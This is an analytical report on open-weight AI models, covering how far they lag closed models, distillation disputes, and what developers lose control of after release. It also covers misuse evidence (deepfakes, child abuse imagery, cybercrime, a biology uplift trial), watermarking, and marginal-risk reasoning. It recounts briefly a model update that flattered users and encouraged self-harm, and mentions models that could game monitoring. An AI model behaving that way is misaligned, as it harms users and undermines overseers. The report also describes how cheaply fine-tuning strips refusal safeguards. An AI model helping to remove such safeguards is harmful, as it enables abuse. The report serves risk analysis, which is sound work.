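Model rankings change quickly, as do the benchmarks used to produce them. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

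Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 in June, while its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 on version 4.3 in September because the questions had become harder. A chart that mixed the two versions would make Anthropic's models appear to have got worse.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that in November 2026, after further changes to the index, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between. The 18-point gap is twice the nine-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 in June, but an unknown part of the increase comes from the changes to the index. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models do worse on some of the added benchmarks, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up.

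Open models come closest in coding. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built for coding, ranked second only to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test built from difficult software projects, when each ran inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. But GLM-5.3's predecessor was far behind on CAISI's PortBench, another software test, so no single figure describes the lag even within coding.

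### What can make the lag misleading

Scores on public benchmarks can rise faster than general ability, because developers can train on similar questions or the questions themselves can end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that its own estimate of the gap may therefore be too short. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor of K3's developer, suspected that K3 had been tuned to the benchmarks ("benchmaxxing") because it was more brittle in places than he expected from its scores.

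Training to the test can't be the full explanation, though, because CTF-Archive is public and open models still trail badly on it. CTF-Archive and PortBench both require long, multi-step work, and open models may be weaker at that.

Poor hosting can instead make open models look worse than they are. Many testers run these models through outside companies to keep private questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. The LessWrong analysis raises this as a possible flaw in private benchmarks. This is less of a concern for CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the models on its own rented servers and reproduced some of the developers' published scores before continuing its tests.

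Closed developers also hold models back for safety or commercial reasons. The best public models are then behind the best unreleased ones, so every published estimate of the lag is too short by an unknown amount. This matters a great deal when comparing the research standing of companies or countries, but a customer choosing between two available products can ignore it.

For people who run models themselves, the lag is longer than any headline figure, because few have the hardware for the largest models. Mozilla recommends 64 or more processors for serving Kimi K3, and the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, ask for at least eight NVIDIA GB300s. On the index at the beginning of September, the best open model that fitted on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fitted on a single processor was 23 points below.

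Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. This figure is older than the others but the most relevant to home computers. A capability may therefore reach open-weight models four to eight months after closed ones, and home computers some time after that.

### Distillation and how much it explains

Closed developers say the lag is so short because Chinese companies copy from them through distillation, the technique DeepSeek used to train small models on R1's outputs.

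In its simplest form, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and collects the answers. It discards the bad ones and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest one token at a time. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. This is ordinary fine-tuning in which another model has written the examples. It needs only an account with the teacher's provider. Somebody who has the teacher's weights can go further and copy the probabilities it assigns to every possible token, which conveys much more per example than the chosen word alone.

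The technique is routine and often entirely permitted. The quarrel is over developers who distil a closed model against its owner's wishes.

Anthropic made that accusation publicly in February 2026. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" campaigns, as The Korea Times reported. Researchers at the security company Graphistry also suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not answer Axios' request for comment.

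Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Outsiders have trouble judging this because the best evidence of who sent which prompts is in the closed companies' account records. Those companies also have a commercial interest in describing a cheaper rival as a copy. It is quite possible that the copying took place but contributed only modestly to the results.

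Public evidence is ambiguous about how much learning from stronger models' answers helps open models. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, against 150.0 for GPT-5. Either learning from a stronger model's answers or half a year of better training methods, many of them published, could have reduced the computation needed by that much.

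Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 has the same problem. The company wrote in its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), that "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Post-training is the work done after a model's main training on large amounts of text. Z.ai kept the GLM-5.2 base model, which shows that a developer can make large gains without an expensive new one. But post-training is also when a developer would normally use distilled answers, so the statement fits both explanations.

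K3's uneven results have prompted a similar argument, and The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain its weakness at cyber attacks. This could happen because closed models refuse or block requests to write exploits, leaving a model trained on their outputs with few good examples to copy. But K3 would show much the same weakness if Moonshot had never focused on cyber attacks.

A better test would be to cut off the supply and see whether the lag grows. Something like this began in autumn 2026. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and American companies increasingly obscure the reasoning their models write before answering, which is valuable training material. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag, which it puts at three to six months, could grow to as much as nine, but nobody has measured such an increase yet. It also cites Epoch's six-to-seven-month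 result as a gap in "intelligence", although Epoch measured only cyber ability.

The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks computing power. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the lost answers or reduced access to chips caused it.

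## What release puts beyond the developer's control, and the misuse recorded so far

The developer of a hosted model has four main controls after launch: putting filters around the model, monitoring users, updating the model and withdrawing it. A developer that publishes the weights loses most of this control.

### Filters, monitoring, updates and withdrawal

Casper and colleagues note that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA publish filters to accompany their open models, but users decide whether to install them.

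The developer can't monitor people who run a downloaded copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the developer can't trace a particular misuse back to its source either. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework jointly with Z.ai, so a company that publishes weights accepts the point. Commercial hosts that rent out access to an open model can do some monitoring, but each host sees only its own customers, and a customer who loses an account can try another host.

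Updates reach only the users who choose to install them. Tse and colleagues worry about this most when many applications are built on the same base model, because those applications share its faults and may fail together.

Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, as they can a model they host themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

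The GPT-4o reversal also depended on OpenAI's willingness to act. If the developer of a closed model ignores a fault, users can't repair the model themselves, so they may be worse off than users of an open one.

### The cost of removing safeguards

Developers usually train language models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, so a downloaded copy also refuses such requests, but further training can remove the refusals.

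In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) put 330 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the share of answers scoring 5, the most harmful score, from 0.3% to 80% for Llama-2 and from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten examples raised its share to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20.

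That price is what OpenAI charged for fine-tuning a closed model, though it is often quoted in debates about open ones. The attack shows that a closed model can also lose its safeguards when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. OpenAI's checks did not stop the attack, but OpenAI could tighten them afterwards, an option Meta did not have for copies of Llama-2.

Safeguards also weakened unintentionally. Qi and colleagues trained both models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, another harmless set, had a somewhat smaller effect. The models may have forgotten part of their earlier training, or the new emphasis on being helpful may have made them less likely to refuse.

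Both models are now old, but Casper and colleagues cite several newer experiments in which fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe when released. They add that compressing a model or merging it with another can also make it less safe. A company that fine-tunes a model on legal terminology should therefore test again whether it refuses harmful requests before using it.

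Casper and colleagues estimate that even if a model's safeguards withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but they are unsure. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new knowledge or abilities, so the danger depends on those it already had.

### One derivative, many users

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to alter one, because somebody else has already done it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, traces how these models spread. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, the company identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, along with 8,164 repackaged copies.

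Makers and repackagers are mostly different people. There were at least 1,055 makers, and 61% of them published only one such model. The repackagers compress models into formats that run on ordinary computers, and three accounts produced 52% of the copies. Programmers then build the copies into applications. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on the code-sharing site GitHub, 110 referred to the messaging service Telegram, where a user only has to message a bot. Thousands of people who don't know how to alter a model can therefore use one that a single skilled person has altered.

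Even the people who make these models now need less skill. In late 2025 a programmer released a tool that automates the work, and output then rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338.

10a Labs concludes that removing an original model from Hugging Face hardly affects supply, since copies remain on other accounts and websites. This is plausible, but the study doesn't measure it. One of the three largest repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, so the data don't show how much harder that account's models became to find. They do suggest that action against a few large repackagers would do more to limit supply than action against hundreds of makers.

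Other counts use different definitions, so they can't be added to these. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), by Lin and colleagues, found 11,598 "uncensored" language models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that the site listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

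Demand is very uneven. The models in the study by Lin and colleagues averaged 15,461 downloads, but the ten most popular had more than 2.5 million each. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the study's models as unsuitable for some audiences. About 41% of the stripped models that 10a Labs studied had between three and eight billion weights, making them small enough for a laptop but far below the frontier.

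### Sexual images of children and deepfakes

Models with their safeguards removed are available online, but that doesn't show that anyone has used them to hurt people. The evidence of actual harm is strongest for sexual images.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the British charity's analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos alone rose from 13 to 3,443, according to the Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the charity put 65% of the videos in its most extreme category and found AI-made material on mainstream commercial platforms as well as the dark web.

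These totals are a poor guide to the rate of growth. If the 2024 and 2025 totals are comparable, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. It seems unlikely that offenders made a third fewer. The Foundation says its video count partly reflects where analysts look and what the public reports, and the same is presumably true of images. Still, a change in search methods could hardly account for the whole rise from 13 videos to 3,443. According to Fortune, the rise did not surprise researchers who have followed the problem for years. In October 2026 the Foundation reported that more AI-made abuse imagery had turned up between January and June than in all of 2025.

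The Foundation notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, but a count of videos doesn't show which model made each one. Casper and colleagues, citing the Foundation's earlier work among other research, say that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. Closed systems also play a part, since NPR reports that people have used popular chatbots to make such images despite their guardrails.

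People adapt open image models to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 adapted models designed to depict a particular person. Most were on the site Civitai, and together they had been downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96% of the 2,000 deepfake models the researchers examined in detail targeted women. Making such a model takes as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

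Hawkins and colleagues counted models and downloads and, for ethical reasons, generated no images, so they can't say how many pictures people made or how many were sexual. They inferred sexual intent from the models' names, tags and descriptions. This probably misses some cases, because Civitai forbids sexual images of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to be discreet. The figures also exclude privately shared models.

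### Cybercrime and influence operations

Researchers studying cybercrime have found many tools but have tied few crimes to them. One of the earliest cases in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* is GPT-J, which EleutherAI released in 2021. It reportedly powered WormGPT and EscapeGPT, two services advertised on underground forums. GPT-J had no refusal training, so criminals didn't have to remove any.

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications it studied, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, and called the rest ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The malicious category includes software for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also applications whose content "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which need not involve a crime. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the applications and did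 not check its accuracy against human judgement. Even an accurate count of malicious applications would not show whether anybody had used them against a victim.

NPR's examples are anecdotes. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing, and a user of a cybercrime forum pointed someone interested in scam calls to a tool for removing safeguards. NPR does not report that an attack or fraud followed. It also describes legitimate uses of models without safeguards, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

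The most precise figures on cyber capability come from laboratory tests rather than records of actual misuse. UK AISI's comparison, for example, shows how far open models get on simulated networks, which is evidence of what criminals could attempt.

Influence operations, meaning covert campaigns to sway public opinion, are the least documented form of misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that open models make such campaigns cheaper, since a user can generate large amounts of text, images or video without the labels that a hosted service might attach. They describe this as a risk and do not document a campaign. The lack of a documented case isn't very reassuring, because nobody holds records of use for models that run on private computers, whereas the developer of a hosted model can search its own records for accounts producing propaganda.

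### Biology

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in biology comes from a controlled experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers split the workflow into separate exercises and used a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

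The team's main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

So few people in either group succeeded that the trial can't rule out a benefit from AI. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

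The secondary results are slightly more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059). People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a beginner would struggle to notice.

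The AI group in the trial had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none of them open-weight. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests, and in that respect were more like a downloaded model than an ordinary hosted one. CAISI judged the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable overall as GPT-5, which participants could use in the trial's last two weeks. CAISI did not measure laboratory advice, but if the two models are about equal there too, DeepSeek V4 Pro might give a beginner similarly modest help.

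The trial is much less informative about later models, models fine-tuned on biology, or users with laboratory training. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

### Tracing models and their outputs

If investigators could tell which model had produced an image, or which released model a stripped one came from, some of these gaps would close. Watermarks are the main approach to identifying outputs. In a scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software that chooses each token uses a secret key to mark a fraction γ of the possible tokens as favoured, and then leans slightly towards them. A reader notices nothing. Somebody with the key counts the favoured tokens, g, in a text of T tokens and calculates

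z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Ordinary text gives a z near zero. If half of all tokens are favoured, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured ones by chance. If it contains 140, z is about 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance.

This suits a hosted service, where the developer controls the software that picks the tokens. But anyone running an open model can switch the watermarking off, as Casper and colleagues point out. Researchers have therefore tried to put watermarks into the weights themselves, for instance by training a model to behave in an unusual, recognisable way, or by adding a faint pattern of noise to the weights.

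These marks are harder to remove but still fragile. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for outputs can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging, quantization or pruning (deleting less important weights). Some noise-based marks are fairly resistant to removal, but not to distillation or to several kinds of modification combined. A watermark may therefore disappear without anyone trying to remove it. The 8,164 copies in 10a Labs' survey had all been compressed because their distributors wanted them to run on cheaper machines.

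Another approach infers a model's ancestry from its weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative model stays much closer to its parent than to a model trained independently. Researchers have used this similarity to reconstruct family trees of models, and have built statistical tests for whether two models share an origin. Testing a single pair takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and new models are added every day.

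The methods also work best for a model with one parent. They work less well for merged models, which have several, and most don't work for distilled models, which may have a different architecture from their teacher and share no weights with it. Somebody who wants to hide a model's origin can make the comparison harder. Ancestry tests are therefore more promising for studying how ordinary derivatives spread, or for enforcing licences against companies that haven't tried to disguise their models, than for catching careful criminals.

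Cryptographic proofs of training could let a developer show, without publishing its training data, that it had left harmful material out. For models trained on trillions of tokens, these proofs currently require too much computation. Tracing isn't yet normal practice either. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded models from 2025.

### Does openness make loss of control more likely?

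In misuse, a person directs a model towards harm. Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them. It is disputed whether publishing weights makes loss of control more likely.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does, but they say they will add it if such evidence appears. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more worried. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he lists "serious alignment problems" with cyber and biological attacks among the dangers of powerful models. An alignment problem is a tendency to pursue aims the developer didn't intend. Amodei thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw.

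Both sides have a commercial interest, since Z.ai publishes weights and Anthropic sells access to closed models. They disagree less than it first appears, because Tse and colleagues make a claim about present evidence, while Amodei describes how the harm could come about and says that testing should settle whether open models add to the risk.

His reasoning is strongest for faults discovered only after release, as happened with GPT-4o. Tse and colleagues partly support it, because they include an ability to game monitoring among their examples of flaws that could spread from one base model to many applications.

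There are also reasons to doubt that openness matters most. Companies run their most capable systems internally before anyone else has access, so people could lose control of a system whose weights were never public. Outside researchers can also search a model for hidden faults more thoroughly when they have its weights. But the lack of evidence so far only weakly supports either side, because nobody can collect much once a model is running on private computers.

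## Marginal risk and what it is measured against

People made fake nude photographs long before anyone published an image model, and criminals broke into company networks before chatbots could write code. A count of crimes involving open-weight models therefore doesn't show how much harm their release caused, because some of those crimes would have happened anyway. Marginal risk is the harm that release adds:

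marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all the possibilities. Absolute risk is the total expected harm in a world that contains the model, whatever its cause.

Capability uplift, a narrower idea, is how much better somebody performs a task with the model than without it, which is what the biology trial measured. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain fraud and 10 succeed. A new model that raises the success rate to 15% causes five more frauds a year, or none if the same people could already get that help from another model. If a model helps no more than existing tools but is so easy to find that 200 people attempt the fraud, it causes ten more frauds a year without any uplift.

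Marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) allowed for this when it reported a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

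### The six steps

A Stanford policy brief of December 2023 urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts. Two months after the brief, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that advice into a method. Its 25 authors include people from Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which all have a stake in open models, though the authors wrote in a personal capacity. The US Commerce Department took up the concept of marginal risk later that year.

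The method has six steps, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. One of the cases the paper works through is sexual images of real people, altered without their consent:

1. *Threat.* Name the misuse, how somebody would carry it out, and who that would be. Here, individuals and online groups make images of acquaintances and public figures.
2. *Existing risk.* Establish how much of this happens without open models. People had long used Photoshop, and a Telegram bot built on older software had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
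3. *Existing defences.* Find out what already limits the harm. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals between them.
4. *Evidence of added risk.* Show what open models change. Somebody can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, after which people with no expertise can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Several real incidents had already caused clear harm.
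5. *Ease of defending against the added risk.* Ask whether new defences could absorb it. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading. Action against models tailored to this purpose, and against the images themselves, is feasible.
6. *Uncertainty and assumptions.* State what the analysis takes for granted. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing those already released.

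Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose considerable marginal risk here. A year later, Hawkins and colleagues counted 35,000 deepfake models, which supports that conclusion, at least on the fourth step.

They reached the opposite verdict on software that finds security weaknesses automatically, judging the marginal risk to be low. Attackers had used such tools for years, and the team knew of no case in which a criminal had succeeded with an open model. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. In reaching this verdict, the team assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved.

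### The same steps applied to Kimi K3

By 2026 models had improved enough to put that assumption in doubt. A related threat, for example, is a criminal group that wants working attacks on browser flaws and can afford to rent the hardware to run Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July 2026.

The existing risk included other capable models. In joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the leading American models did far better than K3, and the open model GLM-5.2 did somewhat worse than K3. Existing defences included software updates, layers of security inside company networks, and the filters and account bans of closed developers. The evidence that K3 adds risk is its lead over GLM-5.2 in those laboratory tests, though none of K3's browser attacks reached the final stage.

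New defences are easier to arrange for hacking than for images. Browser makers can send a fix to most users automatically, though factories and hospitals often update slowly. A developer can also give defenders a head start. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai gave vetted security partners its later model GLM-5.3 to evaluate before it published the weights. The main uncertainties are how much better K3 would perform if fine-tuned for hacking, and how it would perform against a network with active defenders.

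K3's marginal risk depends on the baseline. If the baseline is no AI, all of K3's capabilities count as added risk. Compared with GLM-5.2, K3 added eight percentage points on the browser test and an average of six steps on the simulated company network. Compared with the leading closed models, it added almost nothing, provided criminals can use those models freely. People who disagree about K3's marginal risk may well accept the same test results but use different baselines.

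### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked whether it covered each step fully, partly or not at all. Six of the seven were incomplete. On the fourth step, evidence of added risk, the scores were as follows:

| Misuse studied | Evidence of added risk | Main gap on this step |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | None |
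| Intimate images without consent | Partial | No comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Very little comparison with closed models |
| Personalised scam emails | None | Nothing on getting past existing email protections |
| Malware | None | No incidents, and no comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Covered the cost of writing it, but not of spreading it |
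| Biological weapons | None | No comparison with information already online |

The complete study, by Thiel and colleagues in 2023, shows why the second step is worth doing. It found that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and that most of this came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model. Later researchers can use these measurements as a baseline to tell how much has changed.

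Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, and a gap in the evidence doesn't prove that the risk is low. Their choice of studies also affects the result. The voice-cloning study dates from 2019, before most of the models in question existed. For malware, they rely on the 2023 survey by Seger and colleagues, which covers many risks and treats malware only briefly. But the central finding has held up reasonably well. In 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

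### The argument for release

Supporters of a release can use marginal risk to argue as follows:

1. The right baseline is the world as it is, including every model already in use.
2. Anyone who would misuse the new model can already get its dangerous capabilities elsewhere.
3. Defences will adapt to whatever the release does add.
4. Therefore the release adds little harm.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish that the developer should publish the weights. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework has no way to weigh added risk against added benefit, leaves out the downsides of not releasing the weights, and covers only kinds of harm people have already thought of.

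A developer deciding whether to release a model is right to compare today's world with the model to today's world without it, because withholding the model can't undo anybody else's release. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), for example, compared gpt-oss with both open and closed models then available. But a government that wants to know whether AI as a whole has made biological attacks more likely needs a baseline from before modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they meant.

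Some people would go further and count models that don't exist yet, because they expect a rival to publish an equivalent soon. If a release causes ten units of harm a year and a rival would have published an equal model six months later, the release is responsible for only about five units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Expecting rival releases then makes them more likely.

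The second premise is best supported when the dangerous material is plain information. Kapoor and colleagues observe that open language models can give accurate facts about pandemic-causing viruses, but the same facts are on the internet. They cite two studies in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to such information.

"Available" is a much stronger claim when it refers to another model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out three conditions that must hold before an equally capable but less protected model makes one's own safeguards pointless. They wrote about developers who relax safeguards because a competitor has, but the conditions apply equally well to publishing weights:

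- *Awareness.* Criminals know that the other model exists and can help them. Williams and colleagues consider this questionable, since people may simply use the best-known model.
- *Low switching costs.* Criminals can move to the other model without much trouble. This is usually true, but moving from a hosted model to a downloaded one can take hardware and skill.
- *No complementarities.* Using both models together is no more dangerous than using either one. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because models with different strengths can help with different parts of a task.

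All three conditions concern deliberate misuse. Accidents are different because they increase with the number of people exposed. The existence of one chatbot that gives bad medical advice does not excuse a second with the same fault, because the second harms additional patients.

Defences do adapt, as the third premise says, but at very different speeds. Existing email filters can catch scam messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and a provider can update the filters for all its customers at once. Nobody can push such an update to an image model already on somebody's phone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes society's efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. Tse and colleagues make the premise conditional on how well prepared people are, so the same model may be acceptable to release in one society but not in another, or acceptable only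 later. Whether attackers or defenders gain more varies by field. The estimate of marginal risk should also include the harm done while defences catch up and the money spent on catching up.

### How small increases add up

Using the latest models as the baseline has an awkward consequence. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so total risk can rise a long way without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose risk starts at 100 and each of five releases adds 10% to the level before it. The numbers are purely illustrative:

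| Release | Risk before | Added | Risk after | Total rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 110.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 110.0 | 11.0 | 121.0 | 21% |
| 3 | 121.0 | 12.1 | 133.1 | 33% |
| 4 | 133.1 | 13.3 | 146.4 | 46% |
| 5 | 146.4 | 14.6 | 161.1 | 61% |

The final figure is 100 × 1.1⁵, or about 161. A rule that allows each release to add up to 10% would allow all five. A rule that caps the total rise at 25% above the starting level would stop the third. The fifth release adds about 14.6, compared with 10 for the first, although both are 10% increases. This is another reason to state increases in absolute terms.

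Defenders of the concept can reply that five similar models wouldn't each add 10%. Once criminals have one good model, a second of the same quality gives them little, so an accurate estimate of its added risk would be near zero. This reply is fair for near-copies, but not when each model is somewhat better than the last, as leading open models have been. It also depends on accurate estimates, because a developer that consistently mistakes a 10% increase for zero will never notice the total increase.

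A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would show the total. But it would also attribute to the fifth developer the effects of the first four releases, even though withholding the fifth model would avoid only 14.6 of the 61 units. It makes sense to use both baselines. The developer would base its decision on what its own model adds, while someone else, probably a government, would track the total and have a plan for reducing it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a similar recommendation, that developers state their baseline and prepare to bring total risk down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

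Little has been done so far to limit this drift. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They compare this with aviation, where they can't think of a company that could persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more passenger deaths.

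A proposal by Tse and colleagues has a similar weakness. It would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier, with light checks for releases well below it. But the frontier moves, so a model that needed the strictest tests in 2026 might get only light ones in 2028, even though its abilities hadn't changed. The proposal also includes fixed "red lines", outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other models can do, and these would limit the loosening of tests if developers enforced them.

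Marginal risk is least informative when total risk is highest. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2%, and each model is responsible for about half of that. If three models each have an independent 80% chance, a figure from a reply to the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, the chance of disaster is 99.2%, compared with 96% for only two of them. Each developer can then truthfully say that its model adds just 3.2 percentage points.

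Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at that mine, yet some legal systems hold all the operators liable.

### Harms that leave no record

The fourth step requires evidence, which exists for deepfakes because there are victims and images to count. There would be no such evidence for an engineered pandemic until it was too late. Suppose an attack that would kill a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a release raises this to 1.5 in 1,000. The release then adds 500 expected deaths a year. But the chance of ten years without an attack is 99.0% without the release and 98.5% with it, so a decade without an attack would be almost no evidence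 that the release was safe.

One response is to measure the components of the risk separately: what the model can do, how much it helps a beginner, how many people would try, and which defences they would meet. The biology trial measured one component, and even that result was inconclusive. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting limits with a margin of safety to allow for such uncertainty. Tse and colleagues would apply the same idea to open models, treating them as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones because the developer of an open model can't intervene later.

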